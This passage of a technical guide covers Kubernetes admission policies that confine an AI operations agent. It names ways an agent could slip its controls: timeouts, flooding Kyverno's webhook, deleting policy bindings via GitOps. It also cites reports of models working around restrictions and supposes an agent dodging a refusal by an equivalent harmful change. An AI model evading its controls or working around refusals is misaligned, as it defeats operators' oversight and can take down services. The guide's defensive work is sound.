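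Kyverno can generate VAPs too, and it restores them if someone changes or deletes them, according to Kyverno's *Generate ValidatingAdmissionPolicies*. This helps because no admission policy can prevent the deletion of a binding. However, anyone who can edit the Kyverno policy can also change the generated VAP, and Kyverno can't restore anything while it is down.

Writing the same rule by hand in both VAP and the engine is rarely worth it. A request has to pass both versions, so if someone adds a service account to the approved list in only one, the agent's deployments fail. For `shop`, the operator can keep the agent rules as VAPs and use the engine to verify images and scan for existing unsafe workloads, which VAP can't do. The scan repeats the checks on pod settings, but it can run in report-only mode, where a mismatch between the two versions makes the report wrong but doesn't block any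 requests.

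## How policies stop being enforced, and how to prevent it

The rules for `ops-agent` protect `shop` and `payments` only while the API server can evaluate them, any engine they rely on is running, and nobody has removed them. When one of these conditions fails, the agent's forbidden requests often succeed without an error message, so the operator has to know where to look for the failure.

### Expressions that fail

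A CEL expression fails if it reads a field that the object doesn't have. An example in Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, a proposal about loading policies from disk, makes this mistake. Its validation should refuse privileged containers outside `kube-system`:

```yaml
- expression: "!object.spec.containers.exists(c, c.securityContext.privileged == true)"
```

Many containers have no `securityContext`, so the expression causes an error on ordinary pods. The example sets the failure policy to `Fail`, so the API server would refuse those pods too. The version in the Kubernetes documentation first tests for each field with `has()`.

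Changing the failure policy to `Ignore` would end the complaints, but a request would then pass any check that couldn't run. Kubo's *Is the CEL Rewrite of Your Policy Really the Same?* (2026) describes a team that moved wildcard policies from Kyverno to VAP. The team later noticed that requests for one type of resource had been skipping validation because a CEL runtime error, combined with the failure policy, let them through.

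The Kubernetes documentation confirms that a policy with `failurePolicy: Ignore` lets a request through when its expression fails. Suppose such a policy uses a wildcard to match every resource and reads `object.spec.template.spec.containers`. This works for Deployments, but a CronJob's pod template is elsewhere, so the expression fails on every CronJob and the policy lets them all through. The type checker gives no warning because it doesn't check resources matched by a wildcard.

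The result of an error depends on the binding as well as the failure policy:

| Failure policy | Binding's actions | If a validation is false | If a validation fails with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Fail` (default) | `Deny` | Refuses the request | Refuses the request |
| `Fail` | Only `Warn` or `Audit` | Admits and reports it | Admits and reports it |
| `Ignore` | `Deny` | Refuses the request | Admits the request |
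| `Ignore` | Only `Warn` or `Audit` | Admits and reports it | Admits without a report |

According to the Kubernetes API reference, the failure policy of a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy covers errors and invalid configuration, but not validations that evaluate to false. One sentence in the Kubernetes guide to ValidatingAdmissionPolicy contradicts this, saying the failure policy determines how those validations are handled.

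Agent policies should use `Fail`, and should test for optional fields before reading them. Since v1.29, CEL has had a shorter alternative to `has()`, which returns a default value if anything on the path is missing. With it, the validation in `agent-protected-namespaces` needs only one line:

```yaml
- expression: "oldObject.?metadata.labels['example.com/protected'].orValue('') != 'true'"
```

### Errors in match conditions

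Match conditions can fail in the same way. The API server applies these rules in order:

1. If any condition is false, it skips the policy, even if another condition failed with an error.
2. If all the conditions are true, it evaluates the policy.
3. If a condition failed and none is false, `Fail` refuses the request and `Ignore` skips the policy.

The first rule is a good reason to keep `only-agents` as a separate condition. Suppose the operator adds a second condition that reads a missing label. When an administrator sends a request, `only-agents` is false, so the API server skips the policy despite the error. Only the agents' requests fail, which makes `Fail` a low-risk setting for policies about agents. `scope-labels` applies to almost everyone, so using `Fail` there needs more care.

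The API server's metrics show errors that clients never see:

```bash
kubectl get --raw /metrics | grep -E \
'policy_check_total|match_condition_evaluation_errors|webhook_fail_open_count'
```

In the first metric, any `error_type` other than `no_error` means a check could not run properly. The second counts errors in match conditions, and the third counts requests that the API server let through because a webhook failed. If the cluster has several API servers, the command reads only one server's metrics.

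### Missing parameters and missing bindings

If a binding names a ConfigMap that doesn't exist, `parameterNotFoundAction` decides what happens. But that setting is part of `paramRef`, and a binding can leave out `paramRef` altogether. `params` is then null, so an expression such as `params.data.accounts.split(',')` fails and the failure policy applies. Kubernetes recommends making this the first validation in any policy that needs parameters:

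```yaml
- expression: "params != null"
  message: "params missing but required to bind to this policy"
```

The check makes the validation return false instead of an error, so a binding with `Deny` rejects the request even if the failure policy is `Ignore`. The check doesn't help if someone deletes the custom resource definition that `paramKind` refers to, because the policy is then invalid and the failure policy applies to every request it matches.

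A policy without a binding has no effect. `kubectl get validatingadmissionpolicies` still lists it, and nothing in the agent's responses shows that it is inactive. The cause may be a forgotten file or a misspelled `policyName`. This command lists the bindings with the policy and actions of each:

```bash
kubectl get validatingadmissionpolicybindings -o custom-columns=\
'BINDING:.metadata.name,POLICY:.spec.policyName,ACTIONS:.spec.validationActions'
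```

Every agent policy should appear in the `POLICY` column with the action `Deny`.

### When a webhook is down

Webhook engines such as Gatekeeper and Kyverno can crash, become overloaded or lose their network connection. Each webhook's failure policy determines what the API server then does with requests the engine should have checked. With `Ignore`, Gatekeeper's default, the server admits them. With `Fail`, the default for Kyverno's policies according to Kyverno's *Security*, it rejects them all, including harmless ones.

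A response that exceeds the time limit also counts as a failure. The API server waits 10 seconds for Kyverno by default, and a policy can set any limit from 1 to 30 seconds, according to Kyverno's *ValidatingPolicy*. Under `Ignore`, an agent could bypass the policy by submitting an object large enough to cause a timeout, just as it could by submitting one that exceeds VAP's cost limits.

`Fail` is safer for `payments` but can cause an outage. If Kyverno checks every pod and goes down, controllers can't replace pods that crash, so `shop` gradually loses capacity. Match conditions can limit the webhook to requests from the agents' group, so that under `Fail` a Kyverno outage blocks only the agents. Kyverno writes its own webhook configuration, so the operator should check whether it includes the condition.

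An operator may also be using `Ignore` without knowing it. ControlPlane's *Kyverno End User Threat Model and Hardening Guide* (2026) identifies two startup flags that cause this. `--forceFailurePolicyIgnore` sets `Ignore` on all of Kyverno's webhooks, whatever the individual policies say. `--autoUpdateWebhooks=false` makes Kyverno create its webhooks with `Ignore` by default. This command shows the settings in force:

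```bash
kubectl get validatingwebhookconfigurations -o custom-columns=\
'NAME:.metadata.name,FAILURE:.webhooks[*].failurePolicy,TIMEOUT:.webhooks[*].timeoutSeconds'
```

Mikhalev found that scaling Kyverno to zero removes its webhook configuration, and `failurePolicy: Fail` has no effect without that configuration. An alert on the number of running Kyverno pods would catch both this and an ordinary crash. ControlPlane recommends running three replicas of each Kyverno controller to make a complete outage less likely.

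The agent could also cause an outage by flooding Kyverno's webhook. Kyverno doesn't check that requests to the webhook come from the API server, so any pod that can reach port 9443 can send them, including a pod from a Deployment that `ops-agent` created in `shop`. Depending on the failure policy, the outage would either disable Kyverno's rules or block other people's work.

ControlPlane recommends a NetworkPolicy that accepts webhook traffic only from the API server. Kyverno's sample NetworkPolicy accepts traffic to port 9443 from any source, because selectors don't reliably match the API server or the health checks. For the example cluster, it is easier to restrict outgoing traffic from `shop` so that its pods can't reach Kyverno. Both methods require a network plugin that supports NetworkPolicies.

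### Kyverno settings that weaken enforcement

ControlPlane, a security company, wrote its guide with the CNCF for Kyverno 1.17.1. It describes thirteen threats and concludes that the most significant risks often come from misconfiguration, not from flaws in the software. The guide analyses typical designs and is not a penetration test, so it doesn't show how common these mistakes are. Four of its findings concern rules that appear to be active but don't refuse the request:

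| Cause | Visible sign | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Kyverno doesn't check requests in its own namespace | Scans report unsafe objects there, but nothing refuses them | Limit write access with RBAC and enforce a Pod Security level |
| A ClusterPolicy only records violations unless it sets `failureAction: Enforce` | Reports contain failures, but users see no refusals | Set `Enforce` |
| Objects that already broke a rule can still be updated | An object keeps failing in reports after an edit | Set `allowExistingViolations: false` |
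| A PolicyException is too broad | Reports show `skip`, or even `pass`, for an unsafe object | Limit exceptions to named objects and one controlled namespace |

Kyverno excludes its own namespace because, if it went down under `Fail`, its webhook could block the new pods it needed in order to recover. An operator who removes the exclusion may have to repair the cluster by hand after an outage. Pod Security Admission avoids this problem because it runs inside the API server. Kyverno's pods already meet the restricted level, so the operator can enforce that level on the namespace. The `agent-scope` policy also keeps `ops-agent` out because the namespace doesn't have the agent-scope label.

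Audit-only rules are common because most sample policies in Kyverno's library use audit mode to avoid disrupting new users. In the newer policy types, the `validationActions` setting controls whether a policy is audit-only.

In `shop`, a privileged Deployment might predate the rules. Even under `Enforce`, a ClusterPolicy would by default let the agent change that Deployment's image and leave the container privileged, because of the exemption for existing violations. `agent-pod-safety` rejects the same edit because it checks the whole new object.

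Creating an exception for an object that already fails a rule also removes the failure from the next scan's report, even though the object hasn't changed. Operators should therefore check the list of exceptions as well as the reports.

### Flaws in the engines

An outside audit of Kyverno in 2023 found no way to bypass its policies. Later flaws show why an operator still has to install updates:

| Flaw | Effect | Fixed in |
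|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-48921 | A user who could create exceptions in one namespace could exempt objects in others | Not applicable if exceptions are off; otherwise set `exceptionNamespace` |
| CVE-2025-46342 | Kyverno could skip rules that select namespaces by label | 1.13.5 and 1.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-22039 | A policy in one namespace could use Kyverno's own permissions in other namespaces | 1.15.3 and 1.16.3 |
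| CVE-2026-122313 | Privilege escalation | 1.19.2 |

CVE-2025-46342 is the most relevant to agents. It sometimes caused Kyverno to skip policies that select namespaces by label, which a Kyverno version of the agent-scope rule could do. Such a policy would still have passed review. The flaw didn't affect the agent rules that run as VAPs, because they don't use Kyverno's code.

CVE-2026-22039 shows why an agent shouldn't write Kyverno policies, even in its own namespace. It also shouldn't write cleanup policies, which make Kyverno delete objects on a schedule. If `ops-agent` could create a CleanupPolicy in `shop`, Kyverno would delete objects there under its own account, so rules about the agent's requests wouldn't apply to those deletions. `agent-scope` would allow the agent to create the policy because `shop` is writable, so the agent's Role must not grant that permission.

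### Deleting or changing the policies

Policies created through the Kubernetes API are ordinary objects, and anyone with the right permission can delete them. Once a policy is deleted, requests it would have blocked succeed. The API server's audit log records the deletion, but the agent's requests look normal.

A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy (VAP) created through the API can't stop someone from changing or deleting another VAP, because Kubernetes exempts these policies from VAP checks so that administrators can remove a faulty rule. Webhooks have a similar exemption, so Gatekeeper and Kyverno can't protect admission policies either.

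The sources disagree about whether a VAP can protect webhook configurations. ControlPlane suggests using one as a second layer of protection, but Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* lists webhook configurations among the kinds that API-based policies skip. An operator who wants such a policy should test it with a server-side dry run before relying on it.

Kubernetes also exempts a few kinds that are never stored, such as the SelfSubjectAccessReview that `kubectl auth can-i` sends to check the user's permissions. A policy that blocked such requests could break the cluster's own authentication or authorization. Without the exemption, `agent-scope` would also reject the agent's `can-i` requests as writes to a cluster-scoped resource. Webhooks didn't have this exemption until v1.37, which turns it on by default.

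RBAC is the first defence. `ops-agent` should have no write access to the API group `admissionregistration.k8s.io`, and neither should any account that it can use indirectly. If Flux runs in the namespace `flux-system`, for example, this checks one of its controllers:

```bash
kubectl auth can-i delete validatingadmissionpolicybindings \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:flux-system:kustomize-controller
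```

Flux grants `cluster-admin` to the controller that applies manifests from Git, so the controller can probably delete policy bindings. If the policies' manifests are in a repository where the agent can merge changes, the agent could delete a binding by removing its file. The policies should therefore be in a separate repository where the agent can't merge changes.

### Loading policies from disk

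Manifest-based admission control closes much of this gap. The API server reads policies from files on its own machine, and nobody can see or change them through the Kubernetes API. The feature was alpha and off by default in v1.36, and moved to beta in v1.37. The proposal's criteria for beta include turning it on by default. Even when enabled, it has no effect until an administrator configures the API server to use the directory containing the policy files.

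The setting is `staticManifestsDir`, which takes an absolute path. For VAPs, it belongs under the `ValidatingAdmissionPolicy` plugin in the API server's admission configuration file. The API server's `--admission-control-config-file` flag sets the path to that file. If the API server runs in a pod, the administrator also has to mount the manifest directory into the pod.

A policy on disk can check changes to the policies in the API. The following file protects any policy, binding or webhook configuration with the label `example.com/guarded=true`. It adapts an example from Kubernetes:

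```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: guard-policies.static.k8s.io
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["admissionregistration.k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources:
      - validatingadmissionpolicies
      - validatingadmissionpolicybindings
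      - mutatingadmissionpolicies
      - mutatingadmissionpolicybindings
      - validatingwebhookconfigurations
      - mutatingwebhookconfigurations
  validations:
  - expression: "oldObject.?metadata.labels['example.com/guarded'].orValue('') != 'true'"
    message: "guarded admission configuration can't be changed or deleted"
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
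metadata:
  name: guard-policies-binding.static.k8s.io
spec:
  policyName: guard-policies.static.k8s.io
  validationActions: [Deny]
```

The expression reads `oldObject`, as in `agent-protected-namespaces`, so nobody can bypass the check by removing the label first. The operator has to label both the policy and its binding, because deleting either one ends enforcement.

The guard applies to everyone, so even a routine edit to `agent-scope` requires changing the file first. The operator could exempt `platform-admins` with a match condition, but any account bound to `cluster-admin` could then bypass the guard by impersonating that group. The guard would still protect against accidents and against accounts with narrower permissions.

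Kyverno's webhook configurations shouldn't have the label under this version of the guard, because Kyverno updates them itself and the guard would refuse those updates. A separate rule could refuse only their deletion, but it would also stop Kyverno from cleaning up its own webhooks.

The agent rules can also go on disk. `agent-scope` is the most useful one to move, because it refuses agents' changes to cluster-scoped objects and on disk would cover policies and bindings too. According to the Kubernetes guide, policies on disk can also match the other exempt kinds, so `agent-scope` might start to refuse agents' `kubectl auth can-i` requests. An operator should test this after the move.

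### Restrictions and new ways to fail

Policies on disk can't refer to anything in the API, including parameters, and their bindings can refer only to policies in the same set of files. Webhooks configured on disk need a URL instead of a reference to a Kubernetes Service, so the usual Gatekeeper and Kyverno installations don't work with this method.

Each API server reads its own files, and Kubernetes doesn't synchronize them. If one of three servers has an old copy, it may admit a request that the others refuse. An agent that retries after a refusal could succeed if the load balancer sends the retry to the outdated server. The metric `apiserver_manifest_admission_config_controller_last_config_info` includes a hash of the files, and this hash should be the same on every server.

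The API server watches the directory and applies valid changes without a restart. If an edit is invalid, it keeps the previous rules and logs an error. But an API server won't start with an invalid file, so a typo can prevent a restart weeks later. Operators should set an alert for failures in `apiserver_manifest_admission_config_controller_automatic_reloads_total`. Deployment tools should write the new version to a temporary file and then rename it, so that the server doesn't read a partly written file.

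These policies are also harder to inspect, because `kubectl` can't list them. An engineer who wants to know why the API server refused a request has to find the rule on the server or in the repository that supplies the files.

Anyone who controls a machine can change the policy files stored on its disk. On a self-managed cluster, a pod that mounts the policy directory from a control-plane node could rewrite those files, so the ban on `hostPath` volumes also protects the policies.

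### Managed clusters

The feature requires access to the API server's startup flags and to files on its host. Managed Kubernetes services usually give customers neither, so an operator can use the feature only if the provider offers a way to supply the files. A cluster running v1.37 may still lack this option.

Without it, the operator has to rely on prevention through RBAC and on fast detection. ControlPlane also considers least-privilege RBAC the most reliable protection for webhook configurations. For the example cluster, a reasonable arrangement is:

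- Let only `platform-admins` and one deployment account write to `admissionregistration.k8s.io`.
- Send an alert whenever the audit log records an update or deletion in that API group.
- Let a GitOps tool restore missing policies from a repository that the agent can't change.
- Run the dry-run command that scales `checkout` to zero as `ops-agent` every few minutes, and send an alert if it succeeds.

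The agent can act after a policy is deleted and before it is restored. The dry run also detects a missing binding or a broken expression, but it tests only `agent-no-scale-to-zero`. Each important policy needs its own test request, and RBAC must allow that request or it will never reach admission.

A similar gap appears when an operator builds a new cluster or restores one from a backup, because API-based policies don't apply until someone creates them. The operator should create the policies and their bindings first, check that they reject a test request, and only then create the agent's RoleBinding.

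## Testing, rollout and reading the denials

A policy that never refuses anything looks the same in `kubectl get` as one that works. To tell them apart, the operator has to send requests whose correct outcome is known, first to an offline tool and then to a test cluster. A trial period with the agent's real traffic then shows whether the rules interfere with its work.

### Tests without a cluster

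For ValidatingAdmissionPolicies (VAPs), pkg.go.dev's *kat* (2026) describes a command-line tool that evaluates policy files with Kubernetes' own CEL libraries. Each test is a file whose name gives the policy, the test and the expected result. This one is called `agent-protected-namespaces.delete-payments.deny.request.yaml`:

```yaml
operation: DELETE
name: payments
userInfo:
  username: system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent
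  groups: ["system:serviceaccounts:agents"]
oldObject:
  apiVersion: v1
  kind: Namespace
  metadata:
    name: payments
    labels:
      example.com/protected: "true"
```

A second file with the same prefix and the ending `.deny.message.txt` can hold the expected error text. This file is worth adding because without it, the test also passes when the wrong rule rejects the request.

The test has to list the agent's groups. If it gives only a username, `only-agents` is false, so the policy never runs and a test that expects "allow" passes anyway. *Kaptest* (pkg.go.dev, 2024), an older tool, catches this because it reports `skip` when a match condition is false. It also reports `error` when an expression fails, whatever the failure policy, but it can't test rules that use `authorizer` or `request.subResource`.

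Gatekeeper has two test commands, `gator verify` and `gator test`, but only `gator verify` suits rules about agents. According to Gatekeeper's *The gator CLI*, it accepts a complete admission request, including the requester and the operation, while `gator test` has no request data. `gator verify` silently ignores any file that isn't declared as a test suite, so if `kind` is misspelled, none of the tests in that file run. Passing tests also don't show that the webhook receives DELETE requests.

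`kyverno test` covers both VAPs and Kyverno's own policies, and a values file supplies the namespace labels. A test that expects `fail` and gets it appears as "Pass", which can confuse a new user. According to Kyverno, a test in version 1.15 could name a `userinfo` file for the requester. In 1.15.0, expressions that read the username failed with an error if the test supplied no user, so the operator should include one request from an agent and one from a person and check that the results differ.

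Offline tests use objects written by the test author, which can differ from those the API server produces. A Scale object in a test file may include `replicas: 0`, but the API server drops that field when the value is zero. The faulty replica rule in `agent-guardrails` could therefore pass offline tests and still let an agent scale the shop to zero.

### Sending requests as the agent

A server-side dry run goes through authentication, RBAC and admission but stores nothing. Impersonation lets an administrator send the request as the agent:

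```bash
kubectl set image deployment/checkout -n shop \
  web=registry.example.com/shop:2 --dry-run=server \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent
```

This request should succeed. Most forbidden requests need a different setup, because the agent's Role covers only Deployments in `shop`. If `ops-agent` tries to create a privileged CronJob, RBAC refuses it and the admission policy never runs. On a disposable test cluster, the administrator can give a group called `policy-tests` full rights and add it to the agent's identity:

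```bash
kubectl create clusterrolebinding policy-tests \
  --clusterrole=cluster-admin --group=policy-tests

kubectl create -f privileged-cronjob.yaml -n shop-test \
  --dry-run=server \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent \
  --as-group=system:serviceaccounts:agents \
  --as-group=policy-tests
```

The error should name `agent-pod-safety` and say that agents may not create privileged containers. Any other error means that something else stopped the request. Three causes are common:

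- Pod Security Admission refuses the pod before the VAP runs. The namespace `shop-test` should have the agent-scope label but no enforced Pod Security level.
- The manifest is invalid. For example, the API server rejects a container that sets both `privileged: true` and `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false`.
- A pod names a service account that doesn't exist. `shop-test` needs both `shop-web` and an unapproved account.

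`kubectl debug` has no dry-run option, so the administrator has to test debug containers with real requests. A dry run also ends before any controller acts, so to test the pod rules for a whole namespace, the administrator has to actually create an unsafe Deployment under a human account and check that no pods appear.

### A matrix of 104 requests

RBAC enforces rules 1 to 3 on the rule sheet, and `kubectl auth can-i` tests them. The matrix covers the other rules. Each forbidden request should break only one rule where possible, because the error message includes only one.

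The largest group combines nine kinds of object (pods and the eight kinds with a pod template) with seven forbidden settings: a privileged container, an added capability such as `SYS_ADMIN`, `hostNetwork`, `hostPID`, `hostIPC`, a `hostPath` volume and an unapproved service account.

| Requests | Number | Expected | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine kinds × seven settings | 63 | Refused | One kind gets through: it is missing from the match constraints. One setting gets through: its validation is faulty. All get through: the binding or the requester test is wrong |
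| A privileged container and an added capability, each as an init container and as a debug container | 4 | Refused | The policy omits a container list or `pods/ephemeralcontainers` |
| Agent deletes `payments`, an unprotected namespace, a custom resource definition and a Deployment in `payments`, and adds an owner reference to a Deployment | 5 | Refused | A rule omits DELETE or reads `object` instead of `oldObject` |
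| Agent removes the protected label directly and through `namespaces/status`, and adds the scope label to `payments`; Flux removes the protected label and creates a namespace with the scope label | 5 | Refused | The rule checks only the new labels, omits a subresource or applies only to agents |
| Agent sets a Deployment and a StatefulSet to zero, each by an edit and by `kubectl scale` | 4 | Refused | The rule omits the `scale` subresource or accepts a missing count |
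| Agent creates a harmless object of each kind, adds `NET_BIND_SERVICE`, changes an image, scales from 3 to 5 and updates a Deployment already at zero | 13 | Allowed | A rule is too broad, or an expression fails on a missing field |
| A person uses the seven settings in a Deployment and scales one to zero both ways; a platform admin removes the protected label | 10 | Allowed | A rule meant for agents applies to everyone |

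That makes 81 requests that the cluster should refuse and 23 that it should allow. A policy that refused everything would score 78%, so the operator should check the score for each group rather than the total score.

Testing a policy with requests it should allow can reveal faults that testing with forbidden requests can't. *How to Let AI Agents Deploy to Kubernetes Without Losing Audit Trails* (Philogene, 2026) includes a policy against privileged containers that reads `c.securityContext.?privileged`. The question mark makes only the last field optional, so the policy probably refuses ordinary pods that have no `securityContext`. Tests that check whether it refuses privileged containers would all still pass. Writing `c.?securityContext.privileged` fixes the fault.

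### From Audit to Deny

Tests show that a rule does what its author meant, but the author may not know everything the agent does in normal work. A trial with `validationActions: [Audit]` reveals which of the agent's normal requests the rule would deny. `Warn` is less suitable because an agent that reads the warnings may change its behaviour.

A rule in audit mode doesn't block any requests. `ops-agent` has no legitimate reason to delete `payments` or mount a node's disk, so the rules against those actions can start with `Deny`. Audit mode is for rules that could block legitimate work, especially the list of approved service accounts. The binding sets the action for every validation in the policy, so the operator has to move the service account rule into its own policy to audit it separately.

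`kyverno apply --cluster` can find some problems in advance by checking a VAP against the objects already in a cluster. The operator should first remove the `only-agents` condition from a copy of the policy, because a stored object has no requester. Each violation in the output identifies an object that the agent won't be able to edit once the rule is in force, unless the edit fixes the violation.

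During the trial, four counts matter:

- The agent's write requests, which show how much the trial has covered.
- Violations by policy and validation, with a person deciding whether each refusal would have been right.
- Errors in expressions, which should be zero.
- Violations by people under rules meant only for agents, which should also be zero.

Two weeks and 300 writes is a reasonable minimum for testing a rule, and the test period should include at least one release and one incident. If the rule wrongly flags none of 300 requests, the rate of wrong refusals is probably below 1% (the upper 95% confidence limit is about 3 divided by the number of requests). This assumes the requests are independent, so 300 requests from an agent that does the same job every night are weaker evidence.

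The operator can switch to `Deny` when all 104 tests give the right result, someone has explained every violation, and a week has passed without a new false positive. The final setting should be `[Deny, Audit]`, because `Deny` alone leaves the details of the violation out of the audit event. Kubernetes doesn't allow `Deny` and `Warn` together. If the switch causes trouble, changing the action back to `Audit` is better than deleting the binding, because violations are still recorded.

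After a policy switches from audit mode to enforcement, refusals may outnumber the violations recorded before the switch. In audit mode, a request that violates the policy succeeds the first time, but an agent may retry a refused request several times. Counting distinct pairs of object and rule makes the two periods comparable.

An operator can test a Gatekeeper rule about agents by setting the constraint's `enforcementAction` to `warn`, which returns the violation to the client without refusing the request.

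### What a refusal looks like in the audit log

The API server writes audit events only if an administrator has configured an audit policy, and Philogene warns that managed services may not export them by default. This policy records the body of every write by an agent and only metadata for everything else:

```yaml
apiVersion: audit.k8s.io/v1
kind: Policy
omitStages: ["RequestReceived"]
rules:
- level: Request
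  userGroups: ["system:serviceaccounts:agents"]
  verbs: ["create", "update", "patch", "delete", "deletecollection"]
- level: Metadata
```

If `ops-agent` tries to add a `hostPath` volume to `checkout`, the event looks roughly like this, with some fields left out:

```json
{
  "kind": "Event",
  "apiVersion": "audit.k8s.io/v1",
  "verb": "patch",
  "user": {"username": "system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent"},
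  "objectRef": {"resource": "deployments", "namespace": "shop", "name": "checkout"},
  "responseStatus": {"status": "Failure", "reason": "Invalid", "code": 422},
  "annotations": {
    "authorization.k8s.io/decision": "allow",
    "validation.policy.admission.k8s.io/validation_failure":
      "[{\"message\":\"agents may not mount directories from the node\",\"policy\":\"agent-pod-safety\",\"binding\":\"agent-pod-safety\",\"expressionIndex\":3,\"validationActions\":[\"Deny\",\"Audit\"]}]"
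  }
}
```

The two annotations, which Kubernetes' *Audit Annotations* defines, show which layer refused the request. RBAC's decision was `allow`, so the refusal came from admission. A decision of `forbid` means that RBAC stopped it. The index counts validations from 0, so 3 is the fourth one in the policy. This command counts violations by agents for each rule:

```bash
jq -r 'select(any(.user.groups[]?; . == "system:serviceaccounts:agents"))
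  | .annotations["validation.policy.admission.k8s.io/validation_failure"] // empty
  | fromjson | .[] | "\(.policy) \(.expressionIndex)"' audit.log | sort | uniq -c
```

A request that breaks two policies may appear under only one of them, because the API server keeps the first value written under each annotation key.

A policy can also record requests that it allows. `agent-no-scale-to-zero` lets an agent cut `checkout` from 20 replicas to one, and this addition to its `spec` puts every such change in the log:

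```yaml
  auditAnnotations:
  - key: replica-change
    valueExpression: "string(variables.before) + ' to ' + string(variables.after)"
```

### Metrics

Metrics are quicker to query than logs and suit alerts, but they don't identify the requester. In Prometheus, a common monitoring system, this query shows a day's results for each agent policy:

```
sum by (policy, enforcement_action) (increase(
  apiserver_validating_admission_policy_check_total{policy=~"agent-.*"}[1d]))
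```

The pull request by DangerOnTheRanger (2022) that introduced the VAP metrics marked this counter as alpha, so the operator should check the label names on the installed version. Dry runs probably increment the counter too. A monitor that tries to scale `checkout` to zero every five minutes would add 288 refusals a day, and an alert should fire if the monitor's refusals fall below that number.

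For Gatekeeper and Kyverno, the API server counts refusals separately for each webhook. Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_rejection_count metric* explains that the label `error_type` is `no_error` for a real refusal and `calling_webhook_error` if the call to the webhook failed. Kyverno's own counter separates results by policy, but it includes background scans, which count the same bad object repeatedly. Kyverno labels each result with its cause, so a count of refusals should include only results labelled `admission_request`.

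### Reviewing exceptions

Wrong denials lead to exceptions, and an exception made in a hurry can stay for years. Each one needs an owner, a reason and an end date. Someone also has to check the dates, because an end date in an annotation doesn't remove the exception. For VAPs, reviewers look for exceptions in the Git history of the policies, bindings and parameters. In Kyverno, `kubectl get policyexceptions -A` lists the exceptions, and reports show which exception caused each skipped result.

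Before approving an exception, the reviewer can rerun the matrix with the exception applied. An exception meant to let one log collector mount one directory should not allow any of the 81 forbidden requests. `kyverno apply` has an `--exception` flag, so the reviewer can check this before anyone installs the exception.

### Writing the refusal for the agent

An agent's tool normally returns the API server's error to the model, which reads it before choosing its next action. If a validation has no message, the error includes the failed expression, such as `object.spec.replicas <= 5`. The agent can see from this which number to change, but not what to do if it needs six replicas.

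A better message gives the rule and the permitted alternative, as the deletion rule by Podala Narasimha does. A `messageExpression` can add details of the request, here for `agent-no-scale-to-zero`:

```yaml
  - expression: "variables.after > 0 || variables.before == 0"
    reason: Forbidden
    message: "agents may not scale a workload to zero; open a pull request"
    messageExpression: >-
      'agents may not scale ' + request.name + ' from ' +
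      string(oldObject.spec.replicas) + ' replicas to 0. Do not retry. ' +
      'To stop this workload, open a pull request and wait for approval.'
```

If the expression fails or produces more than one line, Kubernetes uses the static message. The `reason` field defaults to `Invalid`, which returns status 422. That status usually means a malformed object, so an agent could respond by rewriting the manifest and trying again. Setting `reason` to `Forbidden` returns status 403 instead.

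The denial message shouldn't reveal how to turn the rule off. The one in `agent-scope` states that agents may write only where `example.com/agent-scope=write`, which reveals the label an agent would have to change. "This namespace is outside your scope; ask platform-admins" is safer. The message also shouldn't repeat labels, annotations or other free text from the object, because an attacker could put instructions there and the model would read them in the refusal. Object names are much less risky because they are short and allow few kinds of characters.

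Some tool servers replace API errors with a generic failure message, so the operator should trigger one denial through the agent's own tools and read what the model receives.

### What agents do when refused

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. In an earlier assessment of security incidents during its evaluations, Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop.

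*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found circumvention of restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. For an agent that produces 2,000 completions a day, that would be at most one every five days on average. But most completions probably never run into a restriction, so the rate after a request is denied could be far higher. Operators need that second rate, but none of these sources measures it for agents that run Kubernetes clusters.

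Philogene argues that an agent makes a new decision when it retries, whereas a deployment script repeats the same request. If so, the agent's second attempt may be a different request. An agent that can't scale `checkout` to zero might instead give it an image that doesn't exist. The policies allow that change, and it can also stop the shop. A count of refusals therefore misses workarounds that succeed, so a reviewer should also read the agent's successful writes to the same object in the minutes after a refusal.

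An operator can measure how the wording of a denial affects the agent by giving it tasks on the test cluster that require a forbidden action, such as "take checkout offline". Twenty runs with a bare refusal and twenty with a message that offers a pull request as an alternative would show whether the effect is large.

### When to alert and when to suspend

One refusal is ordinary, and so is one retry. These thresholds are a judgement for `ops-agent`, and the operator should adjust them to the number of refusals seen during the trial:

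| Pattern in ten minutes | Response |
|---|---|
| One or two refusals, then a pull request or no further attempt | Include in the weekly review |
| Three refusals of the same action on the same object | Alert the person on call |
| Refusals of two different actions with the same apparent aim, such as deleting `checkout` and then scaling it to zero | Suspend the agent |
| Five refusals of any kind | Suspend the agent |
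| One attempt to change admission policies, RBAC objects or the labels on `payments`, or to use another identity | Suspend the agent |

The counts have to include RBAC refusals, because `ops-agent` has such a narrow Role that RBAC stops most attempts outside its job, and those attempts never appear in the VAP metrics.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similarly strict response. A classifier watches for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But an operations agent may be stopped halfway through a repair, so the alert should include its last successful change.

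To suspend the agent, the operator can delete its RoleBindings, which removes its read and write access. If Flux or Argo CD manages those bindings, it will restore them unless the operator also pauses the tool or removes the bindings from Git. Deleting the agent's pod isn't enough, because a controller may start a new one with a fresh token. Pods that the agent created in `shop` keep running, so the operator has to check them separately.

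Automatic suspension also lets an attacker disable the agent by planting log text that provokes five refusals. Suspension is usually better than letting a manipulated agent continue, but the shop must be able to run without the agent until someone has read the log.
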